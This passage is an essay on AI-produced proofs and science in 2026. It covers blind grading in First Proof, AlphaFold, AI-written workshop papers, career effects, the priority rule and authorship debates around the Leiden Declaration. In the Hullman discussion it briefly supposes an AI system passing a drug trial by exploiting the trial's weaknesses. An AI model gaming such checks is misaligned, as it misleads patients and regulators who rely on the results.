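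Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) announced that mathematicians would gather to grade AI-generated solutions "blind". The referees knew that AI had produced the solutions, but not which system had produced which, because the organizers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Gilbert explains in *First Proof, Second Proof* that other referees had checked the human solutions some weeks before the test. The project therefore measured how good the AI's proofs were, but could not measure whether referees mark down work because it is labelled as AI-made.

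The grading rules limited how much a dislike of AI could affect the result. Referees had to pass any correct and comprehensible solution with at least "minor revisions", however badly the system had written it or cited its sources. The seven passes are therefore strong evidence that the solutions were correct, but weak evidence that referees would have wanted to publish the papers.

To keep people from calling a problem easy once a machine had solved it, Abouzaid and colleagues also had each contributor write down before the test how new the argument was and how hard the problem had been. Richard Schwartz had adapted his problem from a theorem he had published about Möbius bands, and expected that a good graduate student who knew that work could solve it fairly quickly. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem,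 all by translating his published proof into the new setting, so by the standard he had set the result was good but not astonishing. Another problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, had taken its three contributors four or five weeks. One system solved it by a new approach, and the referees were impressed even though they knew a machine had found it.

Systems did better on a third batch of ten problems in October. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. This time thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Only four of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for their writing. The results of the two batches are not directly comparable, because the third allowed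 longer proofs and penalized wrong answers. Separate scores are still a clear improvement, because they show whether a referee doubted a proof or only disliked how it read.

### Three explanations of a penalty

Someone who gives a lower rating to AI-made work may be doing any of three things.

**Doubting the quality.** The label can be evidence about errors that the reader has not found. Suppose 90% of human proofs in some field are correct but only 60% of AI proofs are. Before reading either, a reader has good reason to trust the human proof more. Now suppose both proofs pass a check that catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct proof. The chance that the human proof is correct rises to about 99%, and the AI's to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, and a nearly perfect check would all but eliminate it. If readers mark the AI proof down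 just as much after such a check as before, reasonable doubt about its correctness does not explain the penalty.

When a theorem is labelled as AI-made, the reader may think that its author did little work or claimed someone else's. This judgment can be fair when deciding whom to hire, and the reader could still think highly of the theorem.

Readers may value something less just because a machine made it, even when its quality is certain and no person is claiming credit.

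An experimenter can separate these by changing one more fact as well as the label:

| What the reader learns | Doubt about quality | Judgment of the author | Dislike of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent checkers accept the proof | Penalty shrinks | Penalty remains | Penalty remains |
| A reliable colleague, not an AI, gave the author the proof | Penalty shrinks | Penalty remains | Penalty disappears |
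| A company posts the AI's proof, with no human author | Penalty remains | Penalty disappears | Penalty remains |

The existing experiments are consistent with people marking down AI-labelled work for a mixture of reasons. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who think AI is accurate, which suggests that doubt about accuracy plays a part. But those people also tend to like technology, so the result does not separate doubt from dislike. Rae's participants mainly judged the author. The results for paintings are harder to interpret, because people may have marked them down for lack of effort, lack of human feeling, or dislike of AI. A general dislike of machines can't be the whole explanation, since Logg and colleagues found that calling advice algorithmic can make people rely on it more.

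### A test for mathematicians

No published experiment appears to have tested whether mathematicians rate the same proof differently depending on who they think found it. Their comments on AI proofs cannot settle this, because they usually know the source. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) reports that, after First Proof's first batch, Mohammed Abouzaid compared the AI's style to 19th-century mathematics, while other mathematicians called one AI proof beautiful. Nikhil Srivastava was repulsed by the steps in an AI proof, but he also knew which proof was the AI's. All of them may have been describing real features of the proofs, and they might have said the same without knowing the source.

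First Proof already collects a human solution and several AI solutions to each problem, which is most of what a proper test needs. An editor could put them all into the same style so that referees could not recognize the AI's proofs by their uneven level of detail. Each referee would then be told the true source of some proofs, chosen at random, and given no source for the others. Nobody would have to lie to the referees. For each proof, the experimenters would compare the ratings from referees who knew the source with those from referees who did not.

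The organizers would first confirm that a proof assistant had accepted every proof, then attach a note saying so to half of them, again chosen at random. If the penalty came from doubt about errors, it should be much smaller for proofs with the note. Referees would separately rate how likely each proof is to be correct, how interesting it is, and how much its author accomplished. At the end they would guess the source of each unlabeled proof, so that the organizers could check whether the editing had worked.

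The main difficulty is finding enough referees. If each rated a single proof, an experiment would need about 64 referees per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 400 per group for a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. With 30 referees split into two groups, it could reliably detect only a very large penalty, of about one standard deviation. Having each referee rate several proofs would help, but the experiment would still need many more mathematicians than First Proof has used so far, each willing to spend days reading proofs.

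## How the experimental sciences differ from mathematics

A claim about a drug or a protein is about the physical world, so scientists have to check it by measurement rather than with a proof assistant. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, says that AI companies put mathematics ahead of other subjects partly because proofs are "objectively verifiable" and neither finding nor checking one requires an experiment.

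In a 2026 post on Planet Musings, a site that collects science blogs, the physicist Matt Strassler writes that even if AI invented seven new theories of quantum gravity, it could not determine which of them applies to our universe. Pagel's count of famous problems solved in 2026 includes one candidate theory of quantum gravity. Lean could confirm that the theory's equations follow from its assumptions, but only an experiment could show that the assumptions are true.

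### Where a measurement settles the matter

Measurement can make it matter less who reached a result, how, and with what tools. Aspirin had been on sale for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Until then, doctors prescribed it because they could see that it relieved pain. Their evidence would have been just as good if a machine had suggested the molecule in 1899.

In *Headlines and inside stories*, Schneider (2026) explains when this kind of trust is reasonable. Tapio Schneider, who leads a climate modeling group at Caltech, wrote the essay as a guest post for Terence Tao's blog two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He distinguishes two roles of science: episteme, the explanatory understanding that people want for its own sake, and techne, the craft of predicting and making things. Techne can be enough without episteme if people can easily check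 the predictions. An AI weather forecasting system may be a black box, meaning that nobody can follow how it gets from data to forecast, but anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather every day. Schneider's other example of a checkable black box is AlphaFold.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The company trained the second version on the large public database of structures that laboratories had worked out. This version also compares each protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.

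Biologists already had a good way to test such a system. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked competitors to predict the structures of proteins from their amino acid sequences, using proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The organizers scored the predictions against measurements, which left little room for a judge's bias against AI to affect the outcome.

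DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and nobody has tested most of them. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score, which helps users see where to be careful but can mislead them. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with laboratory data and found that most matched closely, but that some with very high confidence were wrong about local details or about how the parts of a protein fit together. They concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses but do not replace experiments. However, Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that drug researchers mostly take the predictions at face value and do experiments much later.

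AlphaFold also leaves a lot unexplained. It gives the finished shape, but no account of the steps by which the chain folds or of why it ends up in that shape rather than another. Zakharova asks whether its output counts as scientific knowledge at all, and sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless one can derive them from established scientific principles.
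3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

Zakharova accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that a scientific community can know something that no individual member grasps. The second claim seems easier to doubt. Sailors predicted the tides from the phases of the moon for centuries before Newton explained them, and it would be odd to say that they didn't know when high tide was. Someone could reply that they had knowledge but not yet science. The disagreement would then be about what to call a reliable prediction, and a drug company wouldn't need to settle it to decide whether to rely on AlphaFold.

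The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that researchers normally cope with methods they don't understand by trusting a colleague who does, and that no colleague understands an opaque AI system. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold as a counterexample, since scientists can rely on it without that kind of trust. This seems right for proteins like the ones in CASP. For an unusual protein with no known relatives, AlphaFold's good record on other proteins is weaker evidence, and nobody can inspect its reasoning to check whether that reasoning still applies.

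In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won that year's physics prize for early research on artificial neural networks that helped make AI possible.

The chemistry prize rewarded the people who built the tool, and there was hardly anyone else to reward for the predictions. A user can get a structure from AlphaFold in minutes, so getting one is not an achievement in Bradford's sense, but building the system took years of difficult and competent work. Hassabis, Jumper and their team chose the problem of predicting protein structures and designed a system to solve it. The engineers behind Claude have a weaker claim to credit for the Riemann hypothesis, because Claude is a general-purpose model and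 most of the people who built it were not working on that problem.

### When the test comes too late

A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right, but an aircraft designer can't test a wing in flight until someone has built the aircraft. Engineers building storm drains today have to rely on predictions of how heavy the worst rain will be decades from now. Schneider argues that in the last two cases, people must act on a prediction before they can check it, so they need some other reason to trust it. He proposes an "auditable causal chain" from the assumptions and data to the predicted outcome. People can test each link separately and know where it stops being valid, even though they can't yet test the whole chain.

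For an aircraft, much of that chain consists of computer programs that solve the Navier–Stokes equations approximately. Mathematicians have theories of when such approximations are stable and when they approach the true solution. OpenAI's theorem adds little to this chain. Schneider points out that the equations stop describing a real fluid once its energy is concentrated at very small scales, because the fluid's compressibility and individual molecules then matter. So the infinite speeds in the theorem never occur in nature, and the theorem has little bearing on ordinary turbulence.

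In Schneider's argument, only part of a result's provenance matters. A climate scientist needs to know how a prediction was reached, but not whether a person or a machine did the reasoning, as long as others can audit it. Schneider says the same of proofs. An AI component could be a link in the chain, provided that people could test it alone and knew its limits. The weak point of the argument is that links can pass their separate tests and still go wrong together, for example if an error in simulated clouds feeds back into the simulated temperature. An auditable chain is a good reason for trust, but a weaker one than measuring the final outcome.

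A second reason to care how a researcher reached an empirical result is that readers can't judge the evidence without knowing what else the researcher tried. Suppose an AI agent tests 100 useless ideas, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The agent can expect about five false successes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If it writes up only the best one, the paper will look just like a paper by someone who tested a single idea and found that it worked. Failed attempts don't weaken a proof, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would be just as sound if one of its many agents had found it and all the others had failed.

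Human researchers have the same problem, and some deal with it by registering their plans before they collect data. Another solution is to test the winning idea again on new data, where a useless idea has only a 5% chance of succeeding. But repeating experiments is slow and expensive. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. After about eight years, it had repeated 50 experiments from 23 of the papers, and the effects it found were typically much smaller than the original ones. The papers didn't describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the team to plan a repetition without asking the original researchers for more information. If an AI system had run those experiments and kept no records, the team would have had no one to ask for that information.

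A wrong claim can therefore last a long time. A 2006 paper in *Nature* linked a protein assembly to memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. Other papers cited it more than 2,000 times before the journal retracted it in 2024 because its images showed signs of manipulation. A proof assistant would normally catch a false step in a formal proof on the first run.

A result can pass a test and still leave room for doubt. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment that Tao posed when he presented *Math 2.0*. An AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness. It has also passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking the treatment. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course want it.

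The critics are right about the patient, who may otherwise die soon. But as Hullman points out, the AI may have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Drugs can do well on the wrong measure even without AI. In 2008 American regulators provisionally approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumors, then withdrew the approval in 2011 after further trials did not show that patients lived longer. A system that searched millions of molecules for one that would pass a trial might find such weaknesses more often than people do. The formal certificate would not help much, because it could only be about a mathematical model of the body.

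Hullman argues that someone should be accountable for a scientific claim, meaning they can say what supports it and respond when others challenge it. This requires a record of what the system tried and a person who knows what to check when patients start to fall ill, but not a full explanation of why a drug works, which nobody had for aspirin.

### When the AI does the research

Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as a tool that extends what people can find out, but leaves open whether it might become an inquirer. AlphaFold is a tool. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is closer to an inquirer because it proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code to test them, analyzes the results and writes a paper.

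In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR, the machine learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. People had given the system the workshop's broad topic and picked which of its papers to submit, but did not edit them. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The highest-scoring paper reported that a change to the way a neural network learns had not helped the network combine familiar elements in new ways. Sakana AI withdrew that paper before publication, as it had agreed to do.

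The company noted that workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. It also found that the system had credited a famous type of neural network to a 2016 work instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also got AI-generated papers into ICLR workshops that year. Some academics complained that companies were using unpaid reviewers to test their products without the reviewers' consent, an objection that applies regardless of the papers' quality.

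The AI Scientist is a 2025 system, so its scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now, but they still help explain what peer review measures. The reviewers read the papers without rerunning the experiments, so a good score meant that a paper looked sound and interesting, whereas a good score for AlphaFold in CASP meant that its predictions matched the measurements.

The AI Scientist could do all its experiments on a computer. Physical experiments also have to be interpreted. In 2023 the builders of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group of specialists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop then examined the lab's X-ray data and argued that the lab had probably made no new materials, partly because its automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

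### AI and scientists' careers

Most scientists who use AI use it for only part of a project. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied this kind of use in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later published. They trained a language model to recognize from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI, then applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%, as having used AI. They left out mathematics and computer science because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves.

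| Measure | Result for AI users or AI papers |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist each year | 3.02 times more |
| Citations per scientist each year | 4.84 times more |
| Time to first lead a project | 7.33 years, against 8.70 |
| Range of topics covered | 4.63% narrower |
| How often papers citing the same work also cite one another | 22% less |

The first three rows suggest that AI is good for a scientist's career, but the last two suggest it may be less good for science. Hao and colleagues think research narrows mainly because AI is most useful where there is plenty of data, so it draws scientists toward the same well-studied topics. The narrowing does not come from the later work each AI paper leads to, since papers citing an AI paper cover slightly more ground than those citing other papers.

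A chemist who starts using AI will not necessarily triple her output, because scientists in large, well-funded laboratories may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues partly address this by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and AI users still publish more. They take this as a sign that AI contributes to the difference, but acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage".

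Their definition of an AI user creates another problem. In their analysis of careers, a scientist counts as an AI user if she has published at least one paper that used AI, and someone who writes more papers has more chances to do so. Suppose that half of all scientists write 5 papers each and the other half write 50, over careers of the same length, and that each paper has a 1% chance of using AI, which has no effect on output. About 5% of the first group and 39% of the second will count as AI users. The AI users will then average 45 papers and everyone else 22.5, so AI will appear to double a scientist's output. The comparison of scientists with similar early careers should reduce this bias, but may not remove it.

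Testing whether AI causes the gains would require giving it to randomly chosen scientists, or finding a case in which access depended on something unrelated to their ability. Even then, the answer for most of this period would concern the older methods that dominate the sample, such as programs that classify images, and would reveal little about scientists who give a whole question to an AI system.

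### Method and custom

The experimental sciences have no proof checker, and failed attempts can weaken an experimental result but not a proof. These are differences of method, so a change in scientists' attitudes would not remove them. A journal of experimental science therefore has a good reason to demand a full record of what an AI system tried, even if a mathematics journal with a formal proof does not need such a record to establish that the theorem is true.

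Credit depends more on custom. Scientists have long given high honors for instruments and techniques, such as the 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a way of imaging molecules with electron microscopes. The prize for AlphaFold fits that tradition, whereas no one has won a Fields Medal for building a proof assistant. The two fields also order authors' names differently. Hao and colleagues estimate that only 1.58% of the papers in their sample list authors alphabetically on purpose, so they treat the last author as the project's leader. Pure mathematicians normally use alphabetical order, and a supervisor who suggests a problem to a student often leaves her own name off the paper. A biologist who directs a team of AI agents can think of herself as the head of a laboratory, a role with no established equivalent in mathematics.

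Custom also affects how much checking scientists do. The AI Scientist's experiments ran on a computer, so reviewers could have rerun them, much as volunteers recompiled the Riemann archive, but machine learning reviewers rarely do this. If conferences required authors to submit code that an independent program could run from start to finish, readers would know that the code produced the reported numbers, though they would still have to decide whether the experiment had tested the right thing.

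## What credit is for and whether a machine can hold it

Credit is public recognition that someone is responsible for a result, with the rewards that follow. It serves at least four purposes: it rewards people for their effort, shows who is able to do research, identifies who must answer for any errors, and lets readers express gratitude. When one mathematician finds a proof, checks it and writes it up, her name on the paper serves all these purposes. With an AI-produced result, the system may have had the ideas, while different people wrote the prompt, built the system, checked the proof or explained it.

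### Why being first matters so much

Under the priority rule, nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why scientists fight so bitterly over priority, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a recent example, Tristan Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Merton argued that vanity could not be the whole reason, because modest scientists fought too, and bystanders with nothing to gain joined in. Scientists expect one another to make original discoveries and reward them mainly with recognition. A mathematician cannot stop other people from using her theorem, so recognition for it is almost all she owns.

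In 1965 another sociologist, Warren Hagstrom, compared papers to gifts. Researchers give their papers to journals, which pay them nothing, and colleagues give recognition in return. The comparison fits AI companies fairly well. Weinreich points out that theorems have no immediate monetary value, so a company can share them without giving up profits, and it receives publicity.

Philosophers have asked whether the priority rule is good for science. In 1990 Philip Kitcher argued that researchers who want credit may divide themselves among methods better than researchers who only want the truth. Suppose ten mathematicians are working on a problem worth 100 units of credit. Exactly one of two methods will work, with a 60% chance that it is A and a 40% chance that it is B. Everyone using the right method is equally likely to finish first.

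If each mathematician chose the more promising method, all ten would choose A, and 40% of the time nobody would solve the problem. But each could then expect only 60/10 = 6 units of credit, whereas the first to switch to B could expect 40. Mathematicians who want credit will keep switching until six use A and four use B. At that point each can expect 10 units, and someone is using the right method, whichever it is.

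In 2003, Michael Strevens proposed an explanation for why the second person to make a discovery gets almost no credit. Society gains a lot from the first discovery and very little from a repetition, so the priority rule gives people credit roughly in proportion to what they added. This argument is less convincing in mathematics, where a second proof can explain a theorem much better than the first.

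### Competing with a model

Suppose a mathematician has a 30% chance of solving a problem worth 100 units of credit. Her expected reward is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If a model has an independent 90% chance of solving it before she could, she gets the credit only if she succeeds and the model fails. Her expected reward falls to 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3.

This result holds only if her success is independent of the model's. If the model would succeed whenever she would, she can expect nothing. If she would always succeed in the 10% of cases where the model fails, she can expect 10, still only a third of what she could expect before.

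The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz has been in a similar position. She had worked toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to solve many optimization problems even approximately. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's October collection contained a proof.

The priority rule now gives mathematicians a reason to choose problems that models are bad at. A problem worth only 20 units, with a 50% chance of success and no model competing, has an expected reward of 10, more than three times that of the famous problem. By Kitcher's reasoning, this could be useful, because people would avoid duplicating a machine's work. But they might end up working on problems that no company has tried because nobody cares about the answer. The rule also gives no credit to someone who explains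 a model's proof. Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on exposition and refereeing.

A tie is also harder to interpret if both competitors used the same model. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers who used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on one problem. When two people make the same discovery independently, each has usually shown the ability to make it. Here, readers would need to know what each team added to the model's work.

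### Computers and companies as authors

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author for decades. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 he once used. In 1990 a journal published a very short proof of Dixon's theorem with Ekhad as the only author. Zeilberger wants computers to get the credit he thinks they have earned. The practice did little harm, because readers knew he was responsible for the papers and could ask him about them.

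Most publishers would now reject a paper that lists an AI as an author. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). These are good reasons not to make an AI answerable for a paper, but they don't determine who had the ideas.

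The unit distance paper names OpenAI as its author instead of the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Fortnow that the proof was the whole company's achievement, not just that of the people who prompted the model and checked its work. Fortnow agrees, and compares the paper to the one on the Higgs boson by the "ATLAS Collaboration", which lists nearly 3,000 authors at the end. He thinks OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes the paper. But the ATLAS physicists have a stronger claim than OpenAI's staff because they built their tool for the kind of discovery they made, as AlphaFold's Nobel-winning builders did.

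Fortnow also thinks that a model becomes a tool once a company releases it, so an outsider who solved a problem with a single prompt would not have to list OpenAI as a co-author. This rule is odd if authorship is supposed to show who can prove theorems. The same model could produce the same proof the day before its release and the day after, and only the first proof would be OpenAI's. The rule makes more sense if authorship is about responsibility, since a company cannot vouch for everything its customers publish.

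Calling a system a "tool" can also hide how much it did. Pantsar, in *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research*, explains that mathematicians need not report using a proof assistant, any more than a spell-checker, because people supply the important mathematics. That reasoning doesn't cover a model that supplies the important mathematics, whether or not the model is publicly available.

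The ACM, a large society of computer scientists, has stricter rules, which the mathematician Michael Harris quotes in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. Every author must be an identifiable human being, must have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and must take full responsibility for the paper. If a model finds a proof from one prompt, there may be nobody who meets all three conditions, so the rules, applied strictly, could leave a correct and useful paper with no eligible author.

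### The spanning tree paper

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method for finding one in time proportional to the size of the network, but it relies on random choices. The best method without random choices was very slightly slower. On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) gave an equally fast method without random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the problem had been open for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

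The three authors say an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

Readers learn from the names of Khanna, Putterman and Song who will answer for mistakes and whom to thank for the exposition. Being named also rewards them for the work of checking and rewriting. Nobody who reads their statement will mistake the names for evidence that the three could have found the algorithm themselves.

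A reader who sees only a citation, however, could credit the three authors with the ideas, although they have been completely open about the model's role. In the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cited the paper as KPS26, from the three authors' initials, and, as is normal practice, the entry in its reference list does not mention the model.

Other statements about AI are vaguer. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". A reader can't tell from this who thought of what.

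Even before AI, author lists were not always reliable evidence of ability. Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026) includes a case in which two professors prove a theorem, ask their student to write it up, and leave their own names off the paper to help her career.

### Which functions an AI system can fill

One purpose of credit is to reward effort. As far as anyone knows, a model does not want recognition, and praising it for one proof won't make it work harder on the next. People do respond to recognition, and they can spend months steering a system or verifying its proof. The system's builders worked hard too, but they are already paid for it.

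One function of credit is to show ability, and a model can hold credit for that purpose. A list of the theorems it has proved is good evidence of what it can do, as long as its failures are reported too. For OpenAI's October collection, the success rate was roughly 9%. "OpenAI" is a poor author's name for this purpose because the company has many models and the name doesn't show how much people helped.

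Someone who is responsible for a paper should be able to answer questions about it, correct it, and lose something if the paper is wrong. A model can often do the first two, but it has no career or reputation that it cares about. One reader of Harris's newsletter argued that accountability is meaningful only if it can make a difference to whoever is accountable.

A company can lose customers, so it can take responsibility in this sense. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of its ten August results. Liu reports that three papers had been withdrawn and fourteen revised within days of the October release. A named person is still easier to question and has more to lose from a careless paper.

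Mathematicians sign papers that contain proofs they haven't checked. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a discussion among computer scientists on the TYPES mailing list, one contributor thinks this is fine if the author trusts the co-author who wrote the proof, but "clearly not OK" under current rules if an AI wrote it. The difference is justified because a human co-author takes responsibility for her own part, whereas nobody has checked the AI's part or can answer for it.

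**Expressing gratitude.** People usually thank someone who meant to help them. A reader can be glad that a model found a proof without owing the model anything, but she owes thanks to a person who spent weeks making the proof readable.

### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June 2026 a working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September, and the group spent eight months writing it, with comments from many other mathematicians. The Fields medalists wrote their declaration in about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time for a similar consultation. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which sets out five values:

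1. Proofs provide the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true.
2. Specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness.
3. People can check arguments independently, in principle without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
4. Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
5. Mathematics produces understanding and judgment, as well as results, in communities that choose their own research directions.

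The working group thinks AI threatens all five. Models can produce wrong arguments that look right, and they often reuse people's work without citing it. Hiring and funding may start to favor research that uses AI, disadvantaging people who can't get access to it or who object to the companies that control it. Companies announce results in press releases before outside mathematicians can evaluate them. Researchers may also drift toward problems that suit automation rather than those experts consider important.

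The working group recommends that credit and responsibility rest with humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Its reason is that AI may obscure the collective human labor behind a result but does not replace it. Human authors also remain solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments and citations.

The part about responsibility is well founded, because somebody has to answer for a paper and a model can't fully do that. The part about credit is harder to defend if it means that every theorem must have a human discoverer. Generations of mathematicians developed the number theory used in the unit distance proof and deserve credit for it, but none of them solved Erdős's problem.

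OpenAI takes the opposite view of authorship. When it released its August results, it said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent" how the proof came about. One member of the Leiden working group told Harris privately that the company was being clever and political in taking "all responsibility and no credit". OpenAI still receives plenty of credit, since its name is on the papers and it sells access to its models.

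### Gowers's objection and Harris's answer

Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden conference and is glad the declaration exists, but he did not sign it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds and has its proofs formally checked. No person could take credit or responsibility for the results, but he doubts that this would make them undesirable. Theorems might become like stars, most of which have no name. He also thinks that no human should get credit for solving the unit distance problem.

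Gowers would give more credit for explanations. Suppose person A gets a model to solve an important problem with one prompt, and person B works out how the solution goes and explains it to other mathematicians. Gowers thinks B should get "the lion's share of the credit". This credit would be less like admiration for talent and more like the gratitude people feel to someone who has written a beautiful textbook.

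Gowers's main fear is that people will stop spending years becoming experts. He compares the result to a pandemic that kills every mathematician but leaves the literature intact, so that nobody knows what to do with it. Rewarding B might help prevent this, because B has to become an expert to write the explanation.

Harris, who helped write the declaration, answers Gowers in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. He argues that authorship is a social convention, so who counts as an author is a political choice that logic alone cannot settle. Particle physicists, for example, have adopted very different rules. In 1988 one collaboration at Stanford made all its physicists authors of its physics papers, while a 1994 policy at Fermilab required twelve hours of work a week.

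Harris would count something as an author only if it intended to be one. If a pile of blocks fell and spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he points out that nobody suggested blaming the tank for the Union Carbide gas leak at Bhopal, in India, though courts spent decades deciding who was to blame.

Gowers says only that no human should get credit for certain results. Harris takes him to mean that AI systems should be able to count as authors, but Gowers's claim is compatible with nobody getting credit. The example of the falling blocks supports his claim, because no person would be the author of that proof either. Someone who noticed the proof could claim credit only for noticing it.

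Harris has the better argument about responsibility. People built the tank at Bhopal and ran the plant, just as people decide to run a model and publish its output. Even in Gowers's imagined future, a person or company would have chosen to leave the system running and could be asked to withdraw a false result.

Harris is also right that authorship is a convention, but some conventions work better than others. If a mathematician puts her name on a proof she did not find, people who treat authorship as evidence of ability will draw the wrong conclusion unless she explains what she did.

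### An expert talk or a share of the ownership

Tao endorses the Leiden Declaration. His own rule is that authors should be able to give an expert talk, with proper attribution, on any result they publish. This rule would stop people from publishing AI-written proofs they don't understand, but it would not settle who deserves to be an author.

Fortnow gives the example of a researcher who writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student has mostly been sending the emails to ChatGPT and returning its answers. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, but would find it strange to publish it under one name. Tao's rule wouldn't settle the case, because a student who had contributed nothing could still study the finished paper until she could give an excellent talk on it.

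Weinreich would then let her claim a share of the result. He opposes any use of AI in mathematics, but proposes that if it becomes common anyway, journals should replace authorship with co-ownership. Any mathematician who showed the understanding now expected of an author could become a co-owner, even after publication, so some papers might have hundreds. Weinreich regards a paper as certifying that its author has done mathematics and fully understood a piece of it, and co-ownership would still certify the understanding.

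The two proposals treat Gowers's example differently. Tao's rule would require A to understand the proof before publishing it, but B might still get no authorship. Under co-ownership, B would qualify by understanding the proof, and A would not qualify just by prompting the model. More people could also answer questions if someone found a mistake.

However, co-ownership is a poor way to reward discovery. If one mathematician spent five years finding a proof without AI, and fifty others each spent six months mastering it, all 51 would have the same status. Kitcher's ten mathematicians would have less reason to risk their time on the unlikely method, since they could wait for someone else to succeed and then study the proof. This weaker incentive matters less when a model makes the discovery. For human discoveries, journals could keep a separate record of who found the proof.

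Checking people's understanding would also take a lot of time. Weinreich says that explaining an entire paper to a skeptical audience often amounts to a graduate course. If two examiners spent 30 hours on each claimant, a paper with 100 co-owners would take 6,000 hours of experts' time. An expert talk takes about an hour, but a well-prepared speaker might get through it without understanding the hardest steps. Tao's test would be more reliable if specialists chose some of those steps without warning and asked the speaker to explain them at the board.

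## Tracing the human sources of a machine's proof

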